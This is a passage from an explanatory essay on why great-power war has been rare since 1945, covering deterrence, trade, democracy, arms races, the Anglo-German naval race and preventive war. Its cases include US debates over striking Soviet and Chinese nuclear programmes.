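Mueller also wrote in July 2021 that Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was the only case of one United Nations member invading another to absorb all its territory. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than eight months later. That invasion badly weakens the claim that war between states is dying out, but it does less to weaken the narrower claim about great powers, because Russia and NATO have still avoided fighting each other.

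### Trade, democracy, institutions and alliances

Other explanations rely on ties between states. War interrupts trade, so trading partners have more to lose by fighting. Democratic leaders answer to the voters who fight wars and pay for them. International organizations give governments a place to bargain and exchange information. A powerful ally can protect weaker states and remove their reasons to arm against each other, as the United States did in Western Europe after 1945.

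Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, estimated several of these effects from data on nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. They started with two neighbouring states that were neither allies nor major powers, traded little, shared few organizations, and included at least one undemocratic government. Such a pair had a 0.86 percent chance each year of starting a fatal dispute, a military confrontation in which soldiers die. Oneal and Russett then raised one factor at a time from the 10th percentile for neighbouring states to the 90th, or made the two states allies.

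| Change to the pair | Yearly risk of a fatal dispute | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | – |
| More trade relative to GDP | 0.58% | −32% |
| More democracy in the less democratic state | 0.12% | −86% |
| More shared organizations | 0.49% | −43% |
| An alliance | 0.87% | +1% |
| More unequal power | 0.25% | −71% |
| More trade, democracy and shared organizations together | 0.04% | −95% |

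The effect of trade is too small to explain the long peace alone. If it applied in full to great-power war, it would cut an annual risk of 2 percent to 1.36 percent and raise the chance of 81 peaceful years from 19 to 33 percent. It may well not apply, because the estimate is for minor powers and covers fatal disputes, most of which never become wars. The European powers went to war in 1914 despite trading heavily with each other, and the superpowers avoided war with each other despite trading little.

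Dale Copeland has argued that the effect of trade on peace depends on whether states expect that trade to continue, which might explain why war broke out in 1914. Oneal and Russett tested this by assuming that leaders expect past trends to continue. Pairs of states whose trade had been falling had a slightly lower risk of conflict than pairs whose trade had been rising, the opposite of what Copeland's theory predicts. However, past trends are a crude measure of what leaders expect.

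Democracy has the largest effect in the table apart from the combined one. *Does Democracy Cause Peace* (Ray 2014) traces the modern claim to Dean Babst, who wrote in 1972 that independent nations with elective governments had fought no wars against each other between 1789 and 1941. Gartzke (2000) doubts that democracy itself is the cause. He found that states that vote alike at the United Nations, a sign of shared interests, have fewer disputes even after allowing for democracy, and that the effect of democracy depends on how researchers build their models. India and Pakistan are a possible counterexample, since both had elected governments when they fought in 1999. Above all, democracy cannot explain why the United States did not fight the Soviet Union.

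The evidence that institutions keep the peace is less consistent. D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam found no significant effect of shared membership in international organizations in any of twelve tests. Oneal and Russett, who report this result, attribute it partly to the choice of cases. Mueller thinks institutions are mostly a result of peace. France and Germany created their coal and steel community, the forerunner of the European Union, because they already wanted to avoid another war. The United Nations could not stop Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 because Russia has a veto in the Security Council.

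Alliances make almost no difference on average, but their effect has varied greatly between periods. They reduced conflict between their members much more during the Cold War than before the Second World War, and they helped spread the First World War in 1914.

The figure for unequal power is weak evidence that American predominance kept the peace, because it compares a ratio of 1.3 to 1 with one of about 51 to 1, and no great power has that large a lead over another. In a more realistic comparison, evenly matched pairs of states had about a 15 percent higher risk than pairs in which one state was 50 percent stronger. American predominance may help to explain why Germany and Japan have not fought their former enemies, but the Soviet Union was too strong for it to explain the absence of war between the superpowers during the Cold War.

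### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Nuclear weapons, the United Nations and the main American alliances all appeared within about a decade, just after the deadliest war in history. Comparing the years before and after 1945 is therefore not enough to determine which of them contributed to the peace.

Trade may prevent conflict, but states also trade more when they expect peace. To address this, Oneal and Russett tested whether past trade helped predict disputes between two states after accounting for the pair's earlier disputes. It did, though they also found that fatal disputes reduced later trade. Their method cannot rule out a third cause, such as a growing friendship that first increases trade and later prevents disputes.

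When Nathaniel Beck and colleagues controlled for how long each pair of states had been at peace, the effect of trade on conflict was no longer statistically significant. Oneal and Russett object that the years of peace may themselves result from earlier trade, so this control could remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

Comparing particular pairs of states narrows the possible explanations. The superpowers had little trade, no alliance after 1945 and only one democracy between them, which leaves nuclear deterrence, aversion to war and luck as the main explanations for their peace. France and Germany have had every tie in the table since the 1950s, but Germany has never had nuclear weapons, so mutual nuclear deterrence cannot explain why they have not fought. They belong to what Jervis (2002), in *Theories of War in an Era of Leading-Power Peace*, calls a security community,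 a group of states among which war is unthinkable. The long peace therefore probably includes two kinds of peace, one among friends and one between rivals.

The war in Ukraine is evidence that deterrence explains the peace between rival great powers better than a general aversion to war does. Russia has accepted enormous losses fighting Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, but has not attacked the NATO countries that arm it. NATO's conventional strength may be part of the reason.

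### The stability-instability paradox

Deterrence may make small conflicts more likely. In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described the stability-instability paradox, the idea that two states may be more willing to fight small conflicts with each other when both feel safe from nuclear war. If neither will use nuclear weapons first, a border raid carries less risk of catastrophe.

Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. When at least one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, a conventional war becomes much less likely because starting one is too dangerous. Rivals can also fight through others. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. Some of that may be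 because states that build nuclear weapons tend to have rivals and interests abroad.

India and Pakistan are the best test, because they have fought directly twice since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers posing as militants crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and occupied heights near Kargil that overlooked an Indian supply road. India used infantry, artillery and aircraft to drive them out, but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. On 4 July President Bill Clinton persuaded Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw, and the fighting ended later that month.

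India counts 527 soldiers killed at Kargil, and Pakistan's army has listed 453. The total of 980 is just short of the 1,000 deaths usually required for a conflict to count as a war, but the Correlates of War project includes Kargil because its estimate of Pakistan's losses is higher. Sharif and his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, later disagreed about whether Sharif had approved the operation. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to Clinton, wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing nuclear weapons. Musharraf denied that Pakistan had done so.

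The second conflict began after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it called terrorist infrastructure, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland. The two sides then attacked each other with drones and artillery. On the night of 9–10 May, India hit at least eleven military sites, including an air base near the capital, Islamabad, and Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) estimates that fewer than 200 people died on both sides, possibly most of them near the Line of Control.

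American officials spoke to both governments during the final night, and Indian and Pakistani commanders agreed to a ceasefire by hotline on 10 May, but India says it settled the matter directly with Pakistan. Pakistan claims to have shot down six Indian jets on the first day, but the Stimson Center found evidence for up to four. India said its first strikes had killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said they had killed 40 civilians.

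It is also unclear how close the conflict came to nuclear use. On 9 May, before the heaviest strikes, alarming intelligence led Vice President J. D. Vance to call India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, but nobody has made that intelligence public. The next morning Pakistan announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, then said within hours that none was scheduled.

For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries. She concludes that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control escalation, which encouraged them to take more risks with conventional forces. This is what the paradox predicts. However, the interviews took place after the crisis had ended safely, and interviewees may have wanted to show that their own side had been in control.

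The paradox fits Kargil less well. Pakistan had the weaker army, so if nuclear weapons had made conventional war safe, it should have expected India to hit back with its full strength. Its gamble makes more sense if it was counting on India's fear that the fighting would escalate to nuclear war, which would make Kargil a case of brinkmanship.

India and Pakistan fought wars in 1947, 1965 and 1971, before either had nuclear weapons. The 1971 war killed far more soldiers than the Kargil war of 1999, when both were nuclear-armed. Nuclear weapons may therefore have limited the size of their wars without making fighting more frequent. But nuclear weapons alone cannot explain why India's responses grew from raids just across the Line of Control in 2016 to an airstrike inside Pakistan in 2019 and missile attacks across the country in 2025, because both countries had them throughout this period.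 New weapons, Indian politics and the experience of earlier strikes that did not cause a nuclear war probably contributed.

### Three large nuclear powers in 2026

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump turned the offer down and that no negotiations on a replacement are under way. Washington wants any new agreement to include China. China has resisted, partly because its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI estimated that in early 2025 China had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in Russia's.

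On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But their statement set out no steps towards limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries must first make deep cuts, which may leave some room for talks.

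If nuclear deterrence explains the peace between rivals, that peace can survive without an arms treaty, because deterrence depends on having weapons that would survive an attack, not on equal numbers. A larger Chinese arsenal could make a first strike against China less tempting. But the stability-instability paradox suggests that China might then feel safer using conventional force, for instance against Taiwan. Deterrence would weaken if a country's ability to retaliate were threatened by missile defences, such as the "Golden Dome" Trump has announced, or by AI that could find hidden missiles.

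Having three powers also makes limits harder to agree on. Suppose Russia and China each have 1,500 warheads, and the United States wants as many as both combined, or 3,000. If each rival then built up to 3,000 to match the United States, the American target would rise to 6,000. No set of numbers can satisfy all three, although they could stop building if each cared only about being able to retaliate.

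The other explanations give less reason to expect peace among these three countries. Trade should make war between the United States and China less likely than war between the United States and Russia, which trade far less, but the estimated effect is modest. Shared democracy protects none of the three pairs, since neither China nor Russia is a democracy. All three have a veto in the Security Council, and their separate nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010 have produced no tangible arms control. American alliances may deter attacks on Japan or NATO members, but they could also draw the United States into a local war. If American predominance kept the peace, the danger should grow as China catches up.

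Mueller's theory predicts that peace will continue however many warheads the United States, Russia and China build, as long as all three leaders regard a great-power war as unthinkable. Putin's decision to invade Ukraine raises doubt about whether he does.

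## Whether arms races have led to war

An arms race is a rapid, competitive military build-up by two or more rivals. Now that New START has expired, one may be developing among the United States, Russia and China. People have argued since before the First World War about whether such build-ups make war more likely, by frightening the rival, or less likely, by increasing the losses an attacker would suffer.

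### The spiral and deterrence arguments

Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016) treats the remark as an early version of the spiral argument. A government that arms only to protect itself cannot easily prove it, because most weapons that can repel an attack can also support one. Its rival arms in response, which seems to confirm the first government's fears. The spiral stems from the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe.

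Lewis Fry Richardson, who also studied the sizes of wars, put the spiral into equations. If a state has x weapons and its rival has y, then in each period its stock changes by

ky − ax + g.

Here k measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's weapons, a measures how much the burden of its own weapons holds it back, and g is a grievance that does not depend on weapons. If the two states are identical, the build-up stops once each has g/(a − k) weapons. With g = 10, a = 0.5 and k = 0.3, each stops at 50. If k rises to 0.4, each stops at 100, and if k reaches 0.5, the build-up never stops. A slightly stronger reaction can therefore turn a limited race into an unlimited one. However, the model predicts only how many weapons the states will build, not whether they will fight, because its states react automatically and never decide whether to attack.

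The deterrence argument is that arming can discourage an opponent from going to war. In Fearon's bargaining model, a race that leaves two states evenly matched makes war more damaging for both, which widens the range of settlements that both prefer to fighting. Many people drew a similar lesson from the 1930s, believing that the opponents of Germany and Japan had armed too slowly. Both superpowers applied that lesson to each other during the Cold War.

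Whether it is more dangerous to arm or not to arm depends partly on the rival. Arming is dangerous when the other government is mainly afraid, but so is failing to arm when it is waiting for a chance to attack. Some arms races have ended in war and others have not. Japan built up its forces against Russia after 1895 and attacked in 1904. Britain and France competed in warships from the 1840s to the 1860s without fighting each other. In 1902 Argentina and Chile, both short of money, accepted British mediation, froze their orders for large warships and agreed to reduce their fleets.

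### How often disputes became wars

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a count that seemed to show that arms races make war much more likely. He found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race led to war, compared with three of the 71 others.

Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 and found no clear link between arms races and war. Wallace had never published his measure of arms races, and Diehl could not reproduce it. Wallace's formula may also have counted cases in which only one side was arming. Most of his support came from the world wars, which he had divided into pairs of countries. A war between two alliances of three states each contains nine such pairs, so one war can count as nine arms races that ended in war. Wallace also included pairs that clashed when a world war was already under way, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945.

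Diehl's own count had the opposite weakness, because it contained only 13 disputes that followed an arms race. Three of them led to war. Even if arms races made no difference, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of three or more wars among those 13 disputes.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) combined different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars changed little. The table gives one of her results, for disputes between major powers, and a count from newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals, although the measure of arms races in the newer data is still provisional.

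| Count | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In Sample's data, 14 of the 53 disputes led to war, compared with about six if arms races had made no difference. A gap that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. That figure overstates the certainty because it assumes the disputes are independent, though some involve the same rivals. Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years.

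In the later counts, disputes after an arms race are roughly two or three times as likely to become wars as other disputes, but most still do not. Arms races also preceded only a minority of the wars. Even if they caused the whole difference in escalation rates, they would account for about ten of the 31 wars in Sample's table and about 12 of 200 in the newer data.

### Whether the races caused the wars

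Governments arm when they expect to fight, so arms races could precede wars without causing them. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if, for example, a dispute over territory caused both the arms race and the war. Limiting arms would then do little to prevent war unless the two sides also settled the dispute.

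*Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (Sample, 1998) tested whether other factors explain the link between arms races and war. The link remained strong after Sample controlled for the issue in dispute, earlier disputes between the same states, the balance of power and the burden of military spending. But no dataset records how likely leaders thought war was, which is the factor most likely to affect both their military budgets and their decision to fight.

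Counting only disputes creates another problem, because an arms race that deters a challenge leaves no dispute to count. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals are in arms races and 100 are not. The racing pairs have ten disputes, of which three become wars, and the other pairs have 40 disputes, of which six become wars. A study of disputes would find that racing doubles the risk that a dispute becomes a war, from 15 to 30 percent, even though the racing pairs fought half as many wars.

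Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this by identifying arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. If racing deterred challenges, the racing pairs should have had fewer disputes. They had more, and more wars as well. This is the best statistical evidence against the claim that arms races usually keep the peace. It is weaker evidence that they cause war, because some rivalries are more hostile than others, and the most hostile rivals are probably the likeliest both to race and to fight. Rider returned to the connection between racing and rivalry with Michael Findley and Diehl in a 2011 article, *Just Part of the Game?*

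### Arms races since 1945

Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended the analysis to disputes involving smaller states. Over the whole period, mutual build-ups made war more likely in disputes between two major powers or two minor powers, but not between a major and a minor power. After the Second World War, they no longer made war more likely in disputes between major powers.

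Nuclear deterrence could explain that change, since the United States and the Soviet Union ran an enormous arms race without going to war. But so few disputes between major powers have become wars since 1945 that a link between arms races and war could not show up, whatever the reason for the peace. The result therefore doesn't prove that arms races became safe. A study that counts only wars also leaves out dangers such as the false alarms of the Cold War, which came from forces the superpowers had built for their race.

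Military spending has had little visible effect on war between states in recent decades. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied 161 countries and all armed conflicts since 1948 with at least 25 battle deaths a year. Higher spending had no significant effect on the risk of conflict in the short run. A 12 percent increase was followed ten years later by a 2 percent fall in the risk, or only about half a percentage point, since countries were in conflict in 26 percent of the years studied. The fall came from fewer civil wars, while the risk of war between states did not change noticeably.

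Benmelech and Monteiro also compared pairs of countries, using each pair's combined military spending. They again found no significant effect on direct conflict. When they included indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies, an 11 percent increase in spending went with a 5.3 percent fall in the risk of conflict ten years later. This result depends on only 61 conflicts, some of which were not between states. Combined spending rises even when only one country arms, so it does not measure an arms race.

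They argue that their estimates probably understate the benefit of military spending, because countries that expect war spend more beforehand. That is plausible, but the estimates could also be biased the other way, because a growing economy can both pay for a larger army and make rebellion less attractive. Some of the peace attributed to military spending may then be due to prosperity. The study is therefore weak evidence that arms races between great powers prevent war, though it counts against the idea that higher spending soon leads to fighting.

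### The Anglo-German naval race

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War was partly a race in technology. In 1898 Germany began to build a battle fleet planned by Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. He wanted two large warships for every three British ones, which he hoped would make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. According to Seligmann's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* (2016), Tirpitz reasoned that Britain would need at least 90 battleships to be sure of defeating 60 German ones, and that it could neither afford nor crew so many.

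Tirpitz's plan assumed that battleships would not change much. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which had ten 12-inch guns. A modern battleship of 1905 had four, and the new design made some 50 of Britain's own large warships obsolete, according to *Strategy and Arms Races* (Echevarria 2015). Germany could now start building the new type too, so Britain seemed to be giving up its lead. But Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, expected Britain to gain from every such change because its shipyards could build more ships, and build them faster, than any other country's.

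Fisher was largely right. In a chapter for Mahnken and colleagues, Seligmann calculates that the German naval budget rose by 105 percent between 1905 and 1914, while Britain's rose by 32 percent over nearly the same period. The price of a German battleship rose from 24 million marks to 45 million. In a 1958 essay, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists in *End of the Arms Race* (1987), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that races in the quality of weapons are less likely to lead to war than races in their number. He thought this was partly because races in quality are less of a burden, but in the Anglo-German race better ships added greatly to the burden.

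Historians disagree about whether the Dreadnought, the most famous step in the Anglo-German naval race, was a response to Germany at all. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, writes that until well after 1906 British naval policy responded mainly to other concerns, including France and Russia. Seligmann replies that British naval intelligence was assessing the German danger from the start of the century. They agree that Germany was a leading concern by 1908.

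The race may also have ended before war broke out. Echevarria dates its end to mid-1913. Bönker thinks Britain had won almost as soon as the race began, though German naval leaders struggled to admit it. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany had 26, well short of Tirpitz's two-to-three ratio. After 1912 Germany gave priority to its army and cut the number of large warships it started each year from four to two.

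Seligmann argues that although the naval race ended early, losing it made Germany more dangerous. While Tirpitz still hoped to succeed, he advised against provoking a war because he needed about twenty years of peace to finish his fleet. Once Germany had lost the race, he began to favour fighting before Britain's lead grew further. In October 1913 he said it would be "more honourable" for a great nation to fight, and perhaps go down, than to give up its future.

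That shows what Tirpitz wanted, but it does not show that he brought about the decisions of July 1914, which were mainly about Serbia, Russia and the land war. Bönker concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision to go to war. But it left Britain and Germany hostile and distrustful, and it added to German leaders' panic about losing their place as a world power.

Meanwhile, a race between the continental armies had become more important. Echevarria calls the pre-1914 arms race "less a cause than an effect" of how the great powers threatened each other. After its humiliation in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, for instance, Germany passed two army laws that added 166,000 troops. This sequence supports Echevarria's view of how the build-up started. But a build-up that begins in response to one crisis can still make the next more dangerous, particularly if a government fears that it will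 soon fall behind.

### What military budgets miss

Military spending is a poor measure of a race for a new capability. British defence spending fell by 11 percent, from £66.0 million in 1904 to £58.5 million in 1907, according to figures in the book by Mahnken and colleagues. In those years Britain designed and built HMS Dreadnought, the battleship that transformed the naval race. A researcher who looked for rapid growth in both the British and German budgets would have found no arms race.

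The Dreadnought cost only about £243,000 more than a battleship of the previous year's programme, or 0.4 percent of British defence spending in 1906. The large increases came later, as both navies built whole fleets of the new type. Spending may therefore not start to rise until after the breakthrough, when the first country already has its lead. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to a race, such as higher pay or the routine replacement of old equipment. Crescenzi and Diehl recommended that researchers rely less on spending as a measure.

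Budgets would be even less informative about a race led by private companies, as the AI race is, because most of the money would not count as military spending. The speed of the race matters too. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so Germany had time to respond to the Dreadnought with its own ships. A rival might not have that time if a new capability arrived suddenly or in secret, and these datasets contain few comparable cases.

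## Preventive war and the fear of falling behind

A preventive war is one begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In 1913 Tirpitz began to favour an early war because he expected Germany's position to get worse. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 had started as a preventive war. That is probably too sweeping, but even a few such wars are puzzling, because a rising state that fears an attack could offer its rival generous terms.

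### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

Fearon explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise. Once it can get better terms by threatening war, it will demand them, and its rival knows this in advance. Preventive war therefore does not require a miscalculation, because two governments can agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later and still fight.

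Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. Promises that the rival will never start a war therefore do little to ease that fear.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that war follows when power shifts by more than the two states would save by not fighting. Suppose they dispute a territory that yields 1 a year. The winner of a war keeps all of it, but the war permanently destroys a fraction d of the yield. The rising state's chance of winning will soon increase by Δ. If both states care about future years almost as much as the present one, the declining state will attack when

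Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the yield and the declining state would win 70 percent of the time if it fought today. Fighting now would then give it an average of 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56 of the original yield, each year. If its rival's chance of winning is about to rise from 30 to 60 percent, the rival will soon be able to get 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, by fighting, and will accept no less. That would leave the declining state at most 0.52, which is less than 0.56, so it attacks now. Both would have done better with a permanent split of 0.60 for the declining state and 0.40 for its rival, but the rival would abandon that split as soon as it could get 0.48. If the rival's chance were going to rise only to 50 percent, it could later demand 0.40, which would leave the declining state 0.60 and no reason to attack.

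How much war would destroy matters even more than the size of the shift in power. Δ cannot exceed 1, so if war would destroy at least half the yield, no shift is large enough to meet the condition. In this model, two states that can already destroy each other should have no preventive motive. The danger comes before the weaker state has a second-strike capability, so the early years of nuclear programmes are a good test of the theory.

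Large concessions can sometimes keep the peace. In an example from Slantchev, two states bargain only twice, and the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from three-quarters to one-third between the rounds. The rising state can offer the whole territory in the first round, so war breaks out only if the two states' combined losses from fighting would be worth less than a sixth of the territory. A concession in one round matters much less when the states will bargain over a long future. Fearon adds that a rising state could instead give up some of the sources of its new strength. European diplomats once followed a similar practice, expecting a state that gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains.

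### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A pre-emptive attack responds to a more immediate fear, that the rival is about to strike. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose each of two states would win 65 percent of the wars it started, and war would do each of them damage worth 10 percent of the disputed territory. Each would attack unless it got at least 55 percent of the territory, so no division could satisfy both.

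Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war on its own. Leaders in July 1914 put great value on striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle.

Powell traces preemptive and preventive attacks to the same cause, a shift in power towards a rival. A state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, and that chance is itself a shift in power. The remedies differ, though. Pulling troops back from a border may remove the fear of an imminent attack, but it will not reassure a government worried about its rival's factories and laboratories.

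### Programmes that a rival cannot see

Economic growth rarely changes the balance of power overnight. Most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that if a rival can see such an investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the government from making it, and there is peace. The danger comes from investments that a rival might miss, because a government may make them in the hope of presenting the finished weapon as a fait accompli.

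A simplified example shows how this can lead to attacks on innocent states. Suppose a strike on a nuclear programme would do the stronger state 20 units of harm, while the weaker state getting a bomb would do it 100. The stronger state will attack any programme it can see, so the weaker state will not start one openly. If the stronger state cannot see, it will attack whenever it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 20 percent. The weaker state will therefore start one about 20 percent of the time, since a higher rate would make an attack certain and a lower one would let it build a bomb without being attacked. Four out of five attacks will then hit a state that has no programme. If the harm from a strike falls to 10, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and nine out of ten attacks are mistaken. Debs and Monteiro's own case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors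 found no active nuclear programme.

Visibility prevents war here only because the threat to attack is believable. If the stronger state stood to lose 150 instead of 20 by attacking, it would tolerate its rival having the bomb, and the rival could build one openly.

### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Its leaders knew that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb and that the American advantage would shrink once it had one. According to the theory, this gave them a strong motive for preventive war.

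Some Americans called for preventive war. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. Several air force officers agreed. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. There is little sign that President Truman ever seriously considered attacking.

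The United States could not have won quickly. It had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun Western Europe in response to an attack. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself make Moscow surrender. Washington also thought it had more time, because its intelligence agencies considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

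In April 1950, Truman's advisers argued against preventive war in the policy paper NSC 68. They doubted that an attack would force the Soviet Union to give in, and thought that many Americans would find it morally repugnant. That August, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war for the sake of peace, and the administration disowned the idea. A week later, the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites.

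Washington had also tried to negotiate. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have taken control of dangerous atomic work everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. Moscow refused to accept inspections until the Americans had disarmed. Neither government trusted the other to keep its promise once the balance of power had changed, which is another form of the commitment problem.

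Interest in striking first outlasted the US nuclear monopoly. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence leaders briefed President Kennedy on plans for a nuclear first strike. Some air force and CIA leaders apparently believed that the United States would have a large enough missile lead by late 1963 for such an attack to succeed. Kennedy did not pursue it. Such plans are weak evidence of a preventive motive, though, because they could also serve for a pre-emptive attack.

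### China's programme, 1963–64

Kennedy took a much stronger interest in stopping China, which was weaker than the Soviet Union and had no bomb yet. Burr and Richelson, in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), reconstructed the debate from declassified documents. Kennedy and his advisers considered air strikes and covert paramilitary raids, and American officials discussed preventive action with visitors from Taiwan. The options included tactical nuclear weapons, according to Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, about a White House meeting on 21 June 1963. The entry mentions an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities, and the government left that passage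 out of its published record.

In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would help to limit China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev showed no interest, and historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the strongest case against an attack. He argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power (a small Δ in Powell's model), and that deterrence would work on China as it had on the Soviet Union. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his conclusion that "present policies require no change". Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, liked the study. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, favoured preventive action, but Robert Komer of the National Security Council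 staff told him that if Johnson was right there was less reason to strike.

President Lyndon Johnson discussed preventive action against China's nuclear program with Dean Rusk, McGeorge Bundy, Robert McNamara and the director of the CIA on 15 September 1964. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that they tentatively decided against an unprovoked American strike but agreed to explore joint action with Moscow, possibly including a preventive attack. According to the National Security Archive, it is unclear whether Rusk ever seriously discussed this with the Soviet ambassador. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

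The title of The Diplomat's article overstates the influence of Robert Johnson's study. The Pentagon and the CIA kept planning after he finished it, and the president had other reasons to hold back, including the risk of a wider war in Asia. But the study shows that a government can lose its motive for preventive war by examining how much power the new weapon would really bring.

### The Sino-Soviet border, 1969

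In 1969 the Soviet Union also considered attacking China's nuclear programme. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards near a disputed island in the Ussuri River, killing about thirty, and the two armies fought there again on 15 March. Another clash followed in August on the border of Xinjiang, the region that contained China's nuclear test site.

On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Later that month the CIA director told reporters that the Soviet Union had been sounding out its Eastern European allies about a strike. President Nixon had already concluded that a Soviet defeat of China would harm American interests, and in September a senior State Department official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned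 by a larger war.

The Soviet leaders did not attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister had favoured a massive nuclear strike, while other officers warned that it could lead to an endless war with a country of 800 million people. China had also tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, so if a strike missed a few weapons, China might have used them to destroy a Soviet city. American opposition made an attack even less attractive.

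Moscow may never have meant to strike. Davydov's question, and the press reports that followed, put pressure on Beijing to negotiate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks opened in October. If the soundings were a bluff, the episode was closer to brinkmanship than to preventive war. Fuhrmann believes the Soviet Union seriously contemplated a strike, but from Washington a bluff would have looked much the same.

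### Attacks on weaker states' programmes

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Israel carried out the only two in peacetime, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). The others took place during wars or in the long confrontation with Iraq after 1991.

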